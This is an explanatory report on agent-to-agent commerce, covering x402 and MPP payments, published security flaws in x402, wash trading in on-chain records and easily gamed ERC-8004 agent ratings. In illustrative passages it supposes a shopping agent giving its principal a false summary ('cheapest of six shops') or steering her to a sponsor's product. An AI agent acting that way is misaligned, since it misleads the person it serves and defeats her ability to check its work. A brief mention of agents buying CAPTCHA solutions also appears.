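# Agent-only stores and agent-to-agent commerce: can people still inspect, understand and trust what is bought for them?

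## What agent-only stores are and what it means to inspect a purchase

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which an AI agent carries out at least part of the transaction. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as searching, negotiating and paying, towards a goal someone has given it. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. A buyer agent acts for the buyer and a seller agent for the seller. When both sides use agents, the trade is agent-to-agent commerce. An agent-only store is a seller that designs its offers for software to find, read and pay for, and has no shopping page for people. The practical question is what a person can find out about a purchase before and after software makes it for them.

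A woman buying a dehumidifier from an online shop opens a page with photographs, a specification and a price of $180. Her neighbour, a journalist or a price-comparison site can open the same page, so somebody could notice if the shop charged her more than other people. She looks at two other models and rejects them for reasons she could still give a week later. The basket shows her the total with tax and delivery before she pays. Afterwards she has an email receipt, a line on her card statement and the machine itself.

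Now suppose she asks a buyer agent for something suited to a damp basement for under $200. It messages the seller agents of several shops. One offers a model at $195, her agent asks for less, and the two settle on $184 with a longer warranty. Her agent pays and sends her a two-line message. She still has the card statement and the machine. But the shop's offer existed only in messages between two programs, so there is no listing to go back to and no price that other shoppers could see. She never saw a basket, and she does not know which models her agent turned down or whether it looked at them properly. Software could record all this far better than a shopper could remember it, but someone has to decide to keep that record and let her see it.

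How much she loses depends on how much of the purchase she leaves to the agent. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of such agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of autonomy. An advisory agent only recommends. A supervised agent makes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. A delegated agent spends within a policy, and people review its work from time to time. A fully autonomous agent pursues broad goals, and nobody reviews individual transactions. Consumer products still give agents relatively little autonomy. According to the Polish news report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA i Kanadzie* (2026), OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its assistant pay for shopping, to a limited group of American subscribers on 13 November 2026, and the user checks the products, the amount and the card before every payment. Most shoppers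 seem to want that check. In an Okta survey that appears in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), only 31% of consumers said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. A confirmation screen lets the woman see what is in her basket, but not the offers that the agent passed over.

### Four arrangements

In the least novel arrangement, an agent uses a website made for people, reading the page and clicking its buttons as a shopper would. Anyone can open the same page later to help check the purchase, but many merchants block agents. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues sent two kinds of automated visitor, both openly identified, to 555 merchants' sites, and neither could read the home page at 105 of them. An agent that gets in may still lack information it needs. At one resort, an assistant working in a person's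 ordinary browser could read the nightly rate and see that it included a mandatory charge, but the resort had published nothing there about tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether the stay fitted it. The law on these visits is also unsettled. In August 2026 a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts.

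An agent can instead skip the page and call the merchant's checkout interface. This takes a protocol, a published set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed. The protocol lets an agent create a basket, start the checkout and pass on payment credentials, while the seller keeps its own back-end systems and payment processing. A merchant that sells this way often has an ordinary website as well, so a person can compare what the agent paid with the price on the page and easily spot a mismatch.

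When two agents negotiate, there may be no price set in advance. Each agent has private instructions, such as the most its principal will pay, and they settle the terms as they negotiate. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test market of this kind, with buyer and merchant agents under separate control and a record of every step. The study found that checking only the final state of a transaction, which is what a receipt records, can miss errors.

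*Entering the era of the headless merchant*, by a16z crypto, an investor in this field, describes agent-only stores with machine-readable catalogues. The server includes the price in its reply to a request, and the agent pays and receives what it bought in a single exchange. Stores like this already sell services to software. Their prices need not be secret, since anyone able to send the same request may be able to read them, but hardly any shoppers know how. An agent-only store also doesn't need a seller agent. It can run on an ordinary server with a fixed price list, and its prices may be easier to check than the outcome of a negotiation between two agents, even when the shop in that negotiation has a good website.

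### What cheap enquiry could uncover

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) makes the economic case for agent-to-agent commerce, starting with the effort of communicating with a business. A consumer who would like a new tax preparer may stay with the old one because she would have to explain her finances all over again. Firms have tried online forms and voicemail menus, but these often just move the work onto the customer and make the conversation more rigid. What a caterer can do, for example, depends on the date, the guests and their diets, so the website offers little more than a contact form, and a member of staff follows up. An agent that clicks through the site for the customer gets no further than the form. If caterers had agents too, the customer's agent could send the whole request to dozens of them with almost no effort and bring back offers that no website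 lists.

Rothschild and his co-authors expect this to weaken platforms such as Amazon and Expedia, which earn fees partly by standardising how buyers and sellers deal with each other. They also expect it to make very small payments practical, because no person has to handle them. But they add that a company that gives agents away could restrict whom those agents deal with, and that some form of paid placement is very likely where a strong central intermediary matches buyers to sellers. Platforms also vet sellers and settle disputes, and somebody would have to keep doing that.

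All of this is argument rather than measurement, and it dates from May 2025, when few public agents could deal with one another. The mechanism is still plausible, but it makes a purchase harder to check. An offer that a caterer makes up for one customer has no public price to compare it with. As agents get better at finding bespoke terms, it becomes harder for anyone else to judge whether those terms were good.

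### Inspectability, transparency and trust

Inspectability is whether a person can later find out what the seller offered, what the two sides agreed, what the buyer paid and what arrived. Transparency is whether someone tells the person the relevant facts in a form she can understand. Trust is her willingness to rely on the agent, and it is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's reliability. Any of the three can exist without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

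Suppose the woman with the damp basement receives a complete log of her purchase, with nine thousand lines of product codes, timestamps and message fields. A specialist could reconstruct the whole sale from it in a week, but she cannot read it, so she has no more reason to rely on the agent than she had before.

Or suppose she gets a clear summary instead, "cheapest of six shops, free returns", when the agent had asked only two shops and returns cost $25. A false summary strictly discloses nothing, but without a log to check it against, she can't tell it from a true one.

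Or she gets only the dehumidifier. It works, and she is delighted and gives the agent a bigger budget next time, not knowing that another shop had the same model for $149. LaMontagne describes a similar problem with insurance in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*. The agent saves the shopper hours and finds her a price she is happy with, but she can't tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had an incentive to promote a sponsor's policy.

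Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party acts for another, but has its own interests and knows more about what it did. An estate agent on a small commission gains little by holding out another month for a better price, and the homeowner cannot easily tell whether advice to sell is good or just impatient. The company that supplies a software agent may also earn a commission. LaMontagne, summarising work by MIT researchers, contrasts "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers as an alley lends shoes, with agents that people bring themselves. The platform's agent may never show a rival's product, and most users would find it helpful without realising that the platform had narrowed their choice. Regulators share this concern. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* uses the example of a personal agent that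 negotiates, switches providers and buys. The law firm Ashurst lists hidden incentives and mistaken decisions to switch among the risks in that example. The mistakes matter as much as the incentives, because an agent with no conflict of interest can still misread an instruction, and the person it acts for is no better placed to notice.

### Four questions for an audit

Anyone who audits a purchase, whether a regulator or the buyer herself on a Sunday evening, has to answer four questions:

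1. Who authorised the purchase, and within what limits?
2. What did the seller offer?
3. Why did the agent choose this offer?
4. What did the seller deliver?

The useful record for checking authorisation is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what a buyer has authorised an agent to buy or pay. A payment processor's record can't replace it, because it shows the amount, the merchant, the time and whether the payment went through, but not whether the person wanted the purchase.

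The seller's offer can be hard to recover. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues grade evidence of an offer by what it establishes. The agent's own log shows only that the agent reports having seen certain terms. A merchant's signature shows that the merchant committed itself to the terms, though not that they are true. A page capture by an independent witness shows what the merchant displayed, and when. In full assessments of four large merchants, the team's evidence for every term it could establish came from the agent's own record, and the team saw no signed offer from any merchant before the point of commitment. The team stopped short of checkout, so a completed purchase might have left better evidence. An AI assistant did the rating, which nobody has yet repeated independently, and four merchants assessed on one day are weak evidence about others. A wider check of 330 merchants, using fixed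 rules, also found that prices were hard to establish. Only 115 merchants yielded enough evidence for a ranking, and the team could determine the full cost at 18.

Delivery is easier to check in one respect, because the scan comes from a carrier rather than from the buyer or seller. But the scan is evidence only about the parcel, not its contents. When one program sells data to another, there is no carrier, and the buyer agent may be the only source of evidence about what arrived.

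The last thing to inspect is the agent's reasons. De Valois-Franklin's team point out that signatures in payment protocols cover the transaction but not the decision that led to it, so a buyer can have genuine documents for a poor choice. To judge the choice, she would need to see the offers the agent rejected as well as the one it accepted.

### Kasbah, 1996

*Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, describes an early system that did keep that record, a marketplace they built at the MIT Media Lab in 1996 in which simple programs, without machine learning, bought and sold for their owners. A seller set a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, chose how fast the agent should lower its price, and could require approval of any deal. The agent logged every conversation in short, plain sentences. In the worked example, an agent asks 100 for an ace of spades and sells it for 79, and the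 log shows that nineteen seconds earlier it had refused 81 from the same buyer. Users in a first trial were disappointed when an agent accepted an offer though a better one was available. On 30 October 1996 the lab ran a revised version for 171 symposium guests, who traded cameras, mugs and chocolates for play money. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reports that 510 of the 625 agents made deals and that guests changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average. The team had simplified the agents beforehand because early tests suggested that people felt uncomfortable delegating to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. A one-day event with play money is weak evidence about real shopping, but the builders concluded from their user tests that trust, more than technology, would limit how sophisticated such agents could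 become, and that people would accept them widely only if they could easily understand and control what the agents did.

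## Stores that sell to software: x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol

Kasbah's agents haggled, and their owners could read the negotiations afterwards. In the agent-only stores that have opened since 2025, buyer agents mostly pay the stated price or go elsewhere. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402, a protocol for such payments, in May 2025. Stripe and Tempo, a start-up with its own blockchain, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) for the same purpose in March 2026. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and on most blockchains anyone can look up a payment.

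### One x402 purchase, message by message

Suppose a buyer agent needs last winter's temperatures for one postcode, and a server sells them for a cent. The agent sends the server the same kind of request a browser sends to open a web page. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", instead of the temperatures. This code dates from the early web but went largely unused for decades.

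The code comes with a quote that states how much to pay, in which asset, on which network and to which address, according to Fireblocks' developer documentation on x402. The asset is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency, in this case the US dollar.

The agent accepts by signing a payment authorisation. The signature covers the merchant's address, the amount, an expiry time and a one-off number that should stop anyone from using the same authorisation twice, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of x402. Before any money moves, the agent sends its original request again with the signature attached.

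To avoid handling the blockchain itself, the server can pass the signature to a facilitator, a service that checks and settles payments for merchants. Coinbase runs one, and its documentation describes the remaining steps. The facilitator checks the payment and reports back to the server. The server fetches the temperatures, holds them and requests settlement. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and reports the result, and the server then sends the temperatures with a confirmation of payment.

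Checking a payment takes milliseconds and settling it takes longer, so the protocol makes them separate steps. Between the two, the merchant has a promise of payment that could still fail. Coinbase's sequence protects the merchant, who can withhold the goods until the money arrives, but a merchant who wants to deliver faster can hand over the goods first and settle later.

Afterwards, the blockchain shows that one address paid another a cent, and when, but it doesn't record the postcode or the temperatures. *x402 Cryptographic Receipts* (Serafini, 2026), which proposes a better confirmation, says the current one adds little. It contains a reference from the facilitator, and an auditor has to contact the facilitator to validate it. The proposal is an individual's draft with no official standing, but this dependence on the facilitator would matter to anyone checking a purchase after the facilitator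 had closed or lost its records.

### What MPP changes

Like x402, MPP begins with a 402 reply and a second request with payment attached. In Stripe's talk *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, the engineer Steve Kaliski used MPP on a test network to buy weather data for his home ZIP code for one cent. x402 focuses on blockchain payments, whereas an MPP server can accept cards, stablecoins and Bitcoin side by side, so the agent has more ways to pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa developed MPP's specifications for card payments.

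To pay by card through Stripe, the agent gives the seller a token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and until a set date. Kaliski made one with a $25 limit, and Stripe accepted a $25 charge but declined one for $50. The limit protects the buyer from a seller that overcharges. It does less to stop an agent from overspending, because the agent creates the token, so somebody has to limit the agent separately.

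MPP also has sessions, for buyers that make many tiny payments to one seller. According to Tempo's *MPP Sessions*, the agent first puts a deposit into escrow on the blockchain. Each time it uses something, it signs a voucher for the running total and sends it directly to the seller. If each request costs 3 cents, the first voucher is for 3 cents, the second for 6 and the third for 9, and each replaces the one before. At the end, the seller submits the latest voucher and collects that sum, and the rest of the deposit goes back to the agent. Tempo compares this to a petrol pump that puts a hold on a card and charges the final amount. The blockchain handles two transactions however many payments the agent makes, which keeps fees down. But after thirty requests, the public ledger shows only the 90-cent total, not the individual requests. x402 sellers can batch payments too. Circle offers a service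 that collects x402 authorisations and settles only the net amounts, in bulk.

An itemised receipt could fill that gap, but MPP's *Receipts* makes the receipt optional. Its sample has four fields (payment method, reference, status and time) and doesn't list what was bought.

### What the headless merchants sell

a16z crypto calls these sellers "headless merchants". In online retail, "headless" used to describe a shop that separated its pages from the systems behind them. A headless merchant drops the customer accounts and the sales team along with the pages.

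The MPP directory, which opened in March 2026, lists services that agents can buy. An agent can search the full text of American company filings, generate pictures with any of several hundred AI models, or have a letter printed and posted. It can also buy solutions to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, so at least one store sells agents a way past the kind of barrier that many ordinary merchants use. Most of the stock is material for an agent's own work. "I'm unaware of an agent that needs a T-shirt," Kaliski said. The principal may therefore see only the report or program her agent produces, and never what it bought to make it.

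According to the investor a16z, the directory opened with over 60 services, at $0.003 to $35 a request, and 894 agents made over 31,000 transactions there in the first week. That is about 35 transactions per agent, but a16z doesn't explain what it counted as one agent, and a few developers running tests could account for much of the total. a16z also says it has not independently verified the information it takes from third parties. Tempo's launch announcement gives the number of services as more than 100, but it came out on opening day, so it has no count of agents or purchases.

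a16z sees the lack of accounts as an advantage because nobody has to sign up or remember to cancel. But accounts also let customers find their past orders and help shops identify customers who complain. Refunds are harder too. Ling and colleagues note that the x402 project's guidance describes its standard payment as irreversible and leaves refunds to the merchant. Other developers have begun to offer refund and escrow services on top of x402.

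Some marketplaces for agents also have web pages for people. Coinbase opened Agentic.Market in April 2026 with a web page for people as well as an interface for agents, and it had 767 services by mid-May. A principal who finds an unfamiliar seller in her agent's spending can see there what it offers, without writing any code. Kaliski showed the same arrangement with Stripe's bookshop, which has a website for people and, at another address, a plain list of the same books for software.

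OKX, another cryptocurrency exchange, opened a marketplace in June 2026 where agents hire one another. A catalogue is less help there, because the work doesn't exist until somebody orders it. In Tempo's example of this kind of hiring, a coordinating agent pays one agent to search the web, another to summarise and a third to check facts, with a payment session for each. The payment records show that all three were paid. To find the source of an error in the finished report, the principal would also need to see what each agent handed to the next.

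### Forty purchases on five dollars

An analyst wants a short report on whether a flour mill is a safe supplier and gives her agent $5 to spend on it. The agent makes eighteen searches of company filings at 5 cents each and opens twelve paid web pages at a cent each. It also buys six old news articles at 20 cents each, three credit summaries at 60 cents each and a chart for 4 cents. The forty purchases total $4.06. The prices are invented but fall within the directory's range. Most of the payments have to be in stablecoins, because Stripe's *MPP* guide sets a minimum of 50 cents for cards and one cent for USDC.

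Before the work starts, the analyst can put only $5 in the agent's wallet and look through a directory to see what sort of thing is on sale. She can't see a list of what the agent will buy, because it decides that as it works. For example, it decides to look for old news articles only after it finds a lawsuit mentioned in the filings.

While the agent works, she can watch her balance fall if her wallet software shows it. The quotes and any offers it rejects pass between programs in a second or two.

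Afterwards she has the report. If the agent paid for each item separately, she can also look up forty transfers on the blockchain, with amounts, times and the sellers' addresses. If it opened a session with each of its five sellers, she finds five totals, such as 90 cents to the filings service. Neither record shows what the agent asked for or received.

She could ask to approve every purchase. At fifteen seconds each, forty approvals take ten minutes, which costs more than the whole budget if her time is worth $40 an hour. The requests would also arrive one at a time, so she would have to stay at her desk while the agent worked. Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments* attributes thirty years of failed micropayment schemes to this kind of friction, in which people hesitate over every sum, however small. She also can't tell whether a filing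 is worth 5 cents until she has read it, and by the tenth request she would probably be clicking yes without looking.

A spending limit suits these purchases better, since she can lose at most $5 from the wallet. But the larger risk is an error in the report. If one of the credit summaries is for a different mill with a similar name, the mistake costs her 60 cents, and perhaps far more when she signs a contract. She needs a list of the forty requests, with prices and results, linked to the statements in the report that rely on them. Then she could use her ten minutes to check the three credit summaries. The payment messages alone don't provide this list, so whoever builds the agent has to keep one.

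### Five conditions for a correct payment

All this assumes that the payments work properly. Ling and colleagues set out five conditions that any x402 payment should meet, tested them on Coinbase's official software kits and on a working AI service from the company Thirdweb, and found ways to break all five.

| Condition | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| Every delivery has a confirmed payment from the buyer to the merchant | The AI service answered a burst of 50 requests and collected payment for 5 |
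| The payment covers the price | With too small a spending allowance, the service answered 50 requests and collected about 2% of what they cost |
| The payment is good for one particular item only | A payment signed for one item unlocked another at the same price in 100 trials out of 100 |
| Each authorisation works once | When many requests arrived together with one authorisation, two got the goods for a single payment in 6% of rounds |
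| Expensive work starts only when the money is confirmed or locked | The AI service produced its answers before payment had settled |

Several of these failures come from the gap between checking a payment and settling it. The AI service streamed its answers and tried to collect payment at the end, so it had already delivered them when a payment failed. The order of steps in Coinbase's documentation would have prevented that loss, though it makes the customer wait.

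These faults usually hurt the merchant, but some can also hurt the person the agent is buying for. A facilitator can stop waiting for a payment and report that it failed, even though it later goes through, so a buyer could pay and get nothing. Some sellers also accept an authorisation for a maximum amount and deduct from it as the agent uses the service. Ling and colleagues found that an eavesdropper who copied such an authorisation could keep using it until the money ran out. With a $1 authorisation and a price of one cent per call, that allowed up to 99 extra calls.

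The third condition matters most for anyone inspecting a purchase. The signature covers the merchant and the amount but not the item, so a valid payment doesn't show what the agent ordered, even when everyone is honest. The four software kits could have made up for this by checking each payment against the request it came with, but none did so reliably.

One problem is pricing, which better code can't fix. Many AI models do a good deal of hidden work before they answer, which the merchant pays for and the buyer never sees. Suppose the same short answer can cost the merchant anything from 1 cent to 16 cents to produce, and the price can depend only on the visible answer. At 4 cents, a buyer with an easy question pays four times the cost, while a buyer who deliberately triggers the most hidden work pays a quarter of it. Lowering the price increases the merchant's worst loss, and raising it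 overcharges the honest buyer more. Ling and colleagues prove that if the hidden work can run to Θ times the length of the visible answer, any such price can leave either the buyer overpaying or the merchant underpaid by a factor of at least √(1 + Θ). Here Θ is 15, so the factor is 4. A merchant could bill for the hidden work instead, but then the buyer would have to trust a count she can't check.

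To see how many working stores might be open to these faults, the team checked all 24,875 listings in Coinbase's directory of x402 services, which came from 915 merchants. Of these merchants, 99.6% offered only the kind of payment whose signature leaves out the item. And 38% of the hosts sold several things at the same price, which a buyer would need to swap one for another. These figures measure exposure rather than actual theft, and the researchers attacked only their own resources and accounts. They note that real attacks of this kind would leave no trace on the blockchain, so nobody can rule them out by checking it.

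For the third condition, Ling and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint of the whole request to what the agent signs. MPP can already tie a payment to an exact request, according to a comparison with x402 on MPP's own website, which recommends MPP as the default choice. Ling and colleagues did not test MPP. Such a signature would help the buyer as well as the merchant. If the analyst's agent kept each signature with the request it covered, she could prove which credit summary the agent had ordered, though not what the server sent back.

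## What x402's public payment records can prove

Anyone can look up an x402 payment on the blockchain without asking the buyer, the seller or a bank. This would make agent-only stores easier to audit than ordinary ones if payment records were enough to inspect a purchase. Several teams have downloaded the records and tried to work out who is buying from whom.

For each of the flour-mill analyst's purchases, the record shows the amount, the time, and the addresses of the payer, the payee and the facilitator that submitted the transfer. It doesn't show what her agent bought, whether it arrived, or anyone's name. An address is a long string of characters that anyone can generate for free, and one person can control thousands of them.

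The record doesn't show whether an AI agent made the payment, either. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigators TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that a simple script can send the same messages as an agent and leave an identical record. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402, so it looks like any other USDC transfer authorised in the same way.

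### Who paid whom

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), Ling, Zhou and colleagues tried to recover some of what is missing. Ling also led the security tests of x402. The new study covers 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched. It also includes a rougher count on another blockchain, Solana.

To identify x402 payments, the team took every USDC transfer on Base that carried the trace of a signed authorisation, then kept those that one of 30 known facilitators had submitted. That left 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million.

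The facilitator submits the transfer, so its address appears as the sender. Counting senders as customers would wrongly attribute 64% of these payments to Coinbase. Ling and colleagues read the signer's address from the authorisation and checked that the money had left that address. They found 491,587 payers and 116,781 recipients.

One person could still own many of those addresses. To group them, the team mapped the addresses as a network linked by transfers. These included the x402 payments, the transfers that funded the payers' wallets, and later transfers out of the sellers' wallets. If one wallet had funded hundreds of payers who all paid the same seller, the team treated the whole group as a cluster. They also linked batches of addresses that shared an ending unlikely to occur by chance. They did not link wallets through exchanges, which fund thousands of unrelated customers.

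Many of the usual signs of fake trading don't help identify it here. A wallet that pays the same tiny sum all night would look suspicious in an art market, but an agent buying weather readings might do that. Common funding doesn't prove the trading is fake either, because a company that supplies wallets for agents may fill them all from one account. So the team focused on whether the money ever reached anyone outside the cluster.

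| Class | What the transfers show | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer paid itself, or all the money stayed inside a closed cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and payee belong to one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside any cluster the team could link to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of one another.

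The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. A single funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address. The payments totaled $415,765, and 98% of that went back to the funder. These payments made up almost a quarter of all those in the study and cost the operator $6,917. Ling and colleagues don't accuse it of fraud. A payment company might move money like this to keep accounts for real customers, but the transfers would then be entries in its own books rather than sales by an independent shop.

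An operator can afford millions of such payments because the facilitator covers the network fee. It may also have a reason to make them, since public rankings sort x402 services by number of transactions. The team estimates that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, though a second method gave $143,000. On 1 January 2026, Coinbase started charging for each settlement, and daily payments began their largest lasting fall. Some big operators were winding down at about the same time, so the charge may not be the only cause.

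### How much of the trade is real

Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine trade between independent parties totalled between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure is everything they couldn't show to be fictitious. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached sellers in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services.

The lower figure isn't a true minimum, however, because it would include a seller who paid itself from a wallet with no visible link to its own. The team accept that finding no link doesn't prove there is none. But the figure also leaves out real shops that never joined the catalogue.

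The catalogue is also a poor guide to which sellers are active. Its 25,163 listings on Base use 811 payment addresses, only 249 of which had ever received at least $10. Two sellers account for more than three-quarters of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. When the team sent one request to each of the 910 servers behind the listings, 474 replied with a demand for payment.

The timing of payments to catalogued services gives some sign that people are behind them. Regular payers of these services mostly paid during certain hours of the day, while payers in the fictitious and internal classes paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. The daily pattern fits human customers, but also agents that work when their principals are awake.

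This sorting relies on inference, and nobody has a list of genuine payments to check it against. The team tested how much the result depends on the weaker evidence. If every cluster identified by common funding alone were innocent, the share of payments classed as fictitious or internal would fall from 85% to 72%.

Ling and colleagues also tried to estimate how many of the unattributed payers were fake. Seven people judged a sample of 500 payers by their behaviour, and the team trained models on the clear cases. The models flagged 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like fakes. But the judges may have mistaken busy, repetitive agents for fakes, and training on their judgments would have reproduced that error in the models, so the team leaves this estimate out of its totals. They promise to release their data and code when the paper is published, which would let others test the method.

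### Why the totals disagree

*The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by Levine, an investment partner at a16z crypto, compares three figures for one 30-day period. Bloomberg had reported $24 million in payments by AI agents, a number from the protocol's website, x402.org. Allium, a data company, found roughly $3 million on the blockchain. An analyst at Artemis, another data company, then removed suspected wash trades and was left with $1.6 million. Wash trades are trades between accounts under common control, usually intended to make a market look busier than it is.

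Wash trades explain only the drop from $3 million to $1.6 million. They are real transfers that appear on the blockchain like any others, so they can't account for the missing $21 million. Levine attributes that gap to immature measurement tools but doesn't say what x402.org had counted.

Totals over longer periods also vary. Visa published one from a study it paid for and carried out with Artemis. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, quotes another from the investment firm Keyrock. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports one from Chainalysis, which traces payments on blockchains.

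| Figure | Period | Value | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402.org, in Bloomberg's report | 30 days | $24 million | Not given by Levine |
| Allium | The same 30 days | About $3 million | Not given by Levine |
| Artemis, without suspected wash trades | The same 30 days | $1.6 million | Not given by Levine |
| Visa and Artemis, without wash trades and tests | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | $15.0 million | 109.6 million |
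| Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | Over $73 million | 176 million |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | 136.7 million |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | 198.9 million |
| Chainalysis, several blockchains | To September 2026 | Over $50 million | Over 165 million |

The periods and blockchains differ, but the choice of what to count can matter far more. On a single blockchain over the same 280 days, Ling and colleagues find $42.3 billion in USDC transfers from addresses that have ever submitted a signed authorisation, most of it unrelated to x402. The transfers that carry such an authorisation total $772 million, and limiting these to known facilitators leaves $44.1 million. Only $13.3 million of that went to services in the catalogue.

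Visa's totals give an average payment of about 14 cents, although its article describes the average as a fraction of a cent. Most payments are smaller than 14 cents because a few large ones pull the average up. In the Chainalysis data, 87% of x402 payments on Base were for 10 cents or less.

Visa's total doesn't independently confirm the $1.6 million in Levine's article, because Artemis supplied both figures. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis keeps the details of its wash-trading filter private so that projects can't learn to evade it. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the adjusted figures. Those figures may also describe only a small group of buyers. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that roughly 4,000 wallets accounted for about 90% of the adjusted spending in a Visa and Artemis analysis.

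After removing suspicious payments, an analyst still has to guess which of the rest came from agents. Hodge took out self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. He then applied two tests, the looser of which accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. About 7.5% of the money passed, or roughly $1.9 million. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. About 0.6% passed, or roughly $150,000. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys the same thing at the same price every day would fail both tests.

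### Can a buyer rely on the ratings?

An agent choosing between unfamiliar sellers might look for reviews. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, provides a public registry of agents and their ratings. Each agent gets a number and a link to a file that describes it and lists its services. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it with a score and up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime". The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working registry for those checks.

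The dataset covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. Few agents looked ready for business. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

The scores are hard to compare because ERC-8004 sets no common scale. Some reviewers score out of 5, others score out of 100, and some record an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry can average whatever scores a buyer selects, and it accepts numbers with up to 38 zeros, positive or negative, so one rating can outweigh all the others. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with a single score of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one score of about −155,000 would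 reduce its average to zero.

A cap of 100 would stop that trick, but agents with only a few ratings could still raise their averages easily. An agent with two ratings that average 85 can reach 90 with one more rating of 100. On each of the three blockchains, the median agent in the researchers' test could reach 90 with one top score. That score costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, while the median agent with traceable income had received 70 cents.

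Reviewers don't have to show they have dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never made the kind of transfer that an x402 payment in USDC requires.

Many reviewers may not be separate people. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, and flagged groups that shared a funder. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings.

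A shared funder is weaker evidence here than in the payments study, where the cluster also had to lead to a common seller. Two strangers can share a funder if a company set up both their wallets. But some of the reviewing looks automated, regardless of who was behind it. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets made no further transactions.

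The designers of ERC-8004 expect other services to decide which reviewers to count, and did not intend the plain average rating as a measure of trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that these services do not yet exist at any scale and would have to start from the same weak ratings. They recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or a verified task.

That would get rid of the crudest fakes, but the payments study suggests that a determined seller could get round it by paying itself a cent from another wallet, attaching the payment to a glowing review and then moving the cent back. Matching a real payment to the right agent can also be difficult. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 cited payments into the same shared escrow account. The escrow paid the agents later, in separate transfers to addresses that didn't match the ones in their ERC-8004 entries.

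### The case for an open ledger

Defenders of public blockchains can fairly reply that outsiders were able to expose the inflated figures because the record is open. Ling and colleagues didn't need permission from lnpay or Coinbase to trace the payments. Levine bought the data for his article through x402 for 47 cents. If a card company published a misleading count of purchases by agents, outsiders couldn't download its customers' payments to check it.

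x402's public payment records could help the analyst before she spends anything. A specialist could warn her that nearly all of a seller's income comes from wallets with the same funder. She might then choose another seller, or at least stop treating the first one's sales figures as a recommendation.

Researchers can prove only the clumsy fakes, such as wallets that pay themselves. An operator who funded each wallet separately and never returned the money to its source would be much harder to catch. Trackers also disagree about payment totals, even though the records are public. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* cites about $367,950 in payments for the busiest week of the year, while Bitcoinist's *AI Agents Move 3.3M USDC Through Solana x402 Payments* reports $3.3 million in one week on Solana alone. The week with the most payments may not be the week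 in which the most money moved, but neither article gives enough detail to reconcile the two figures.

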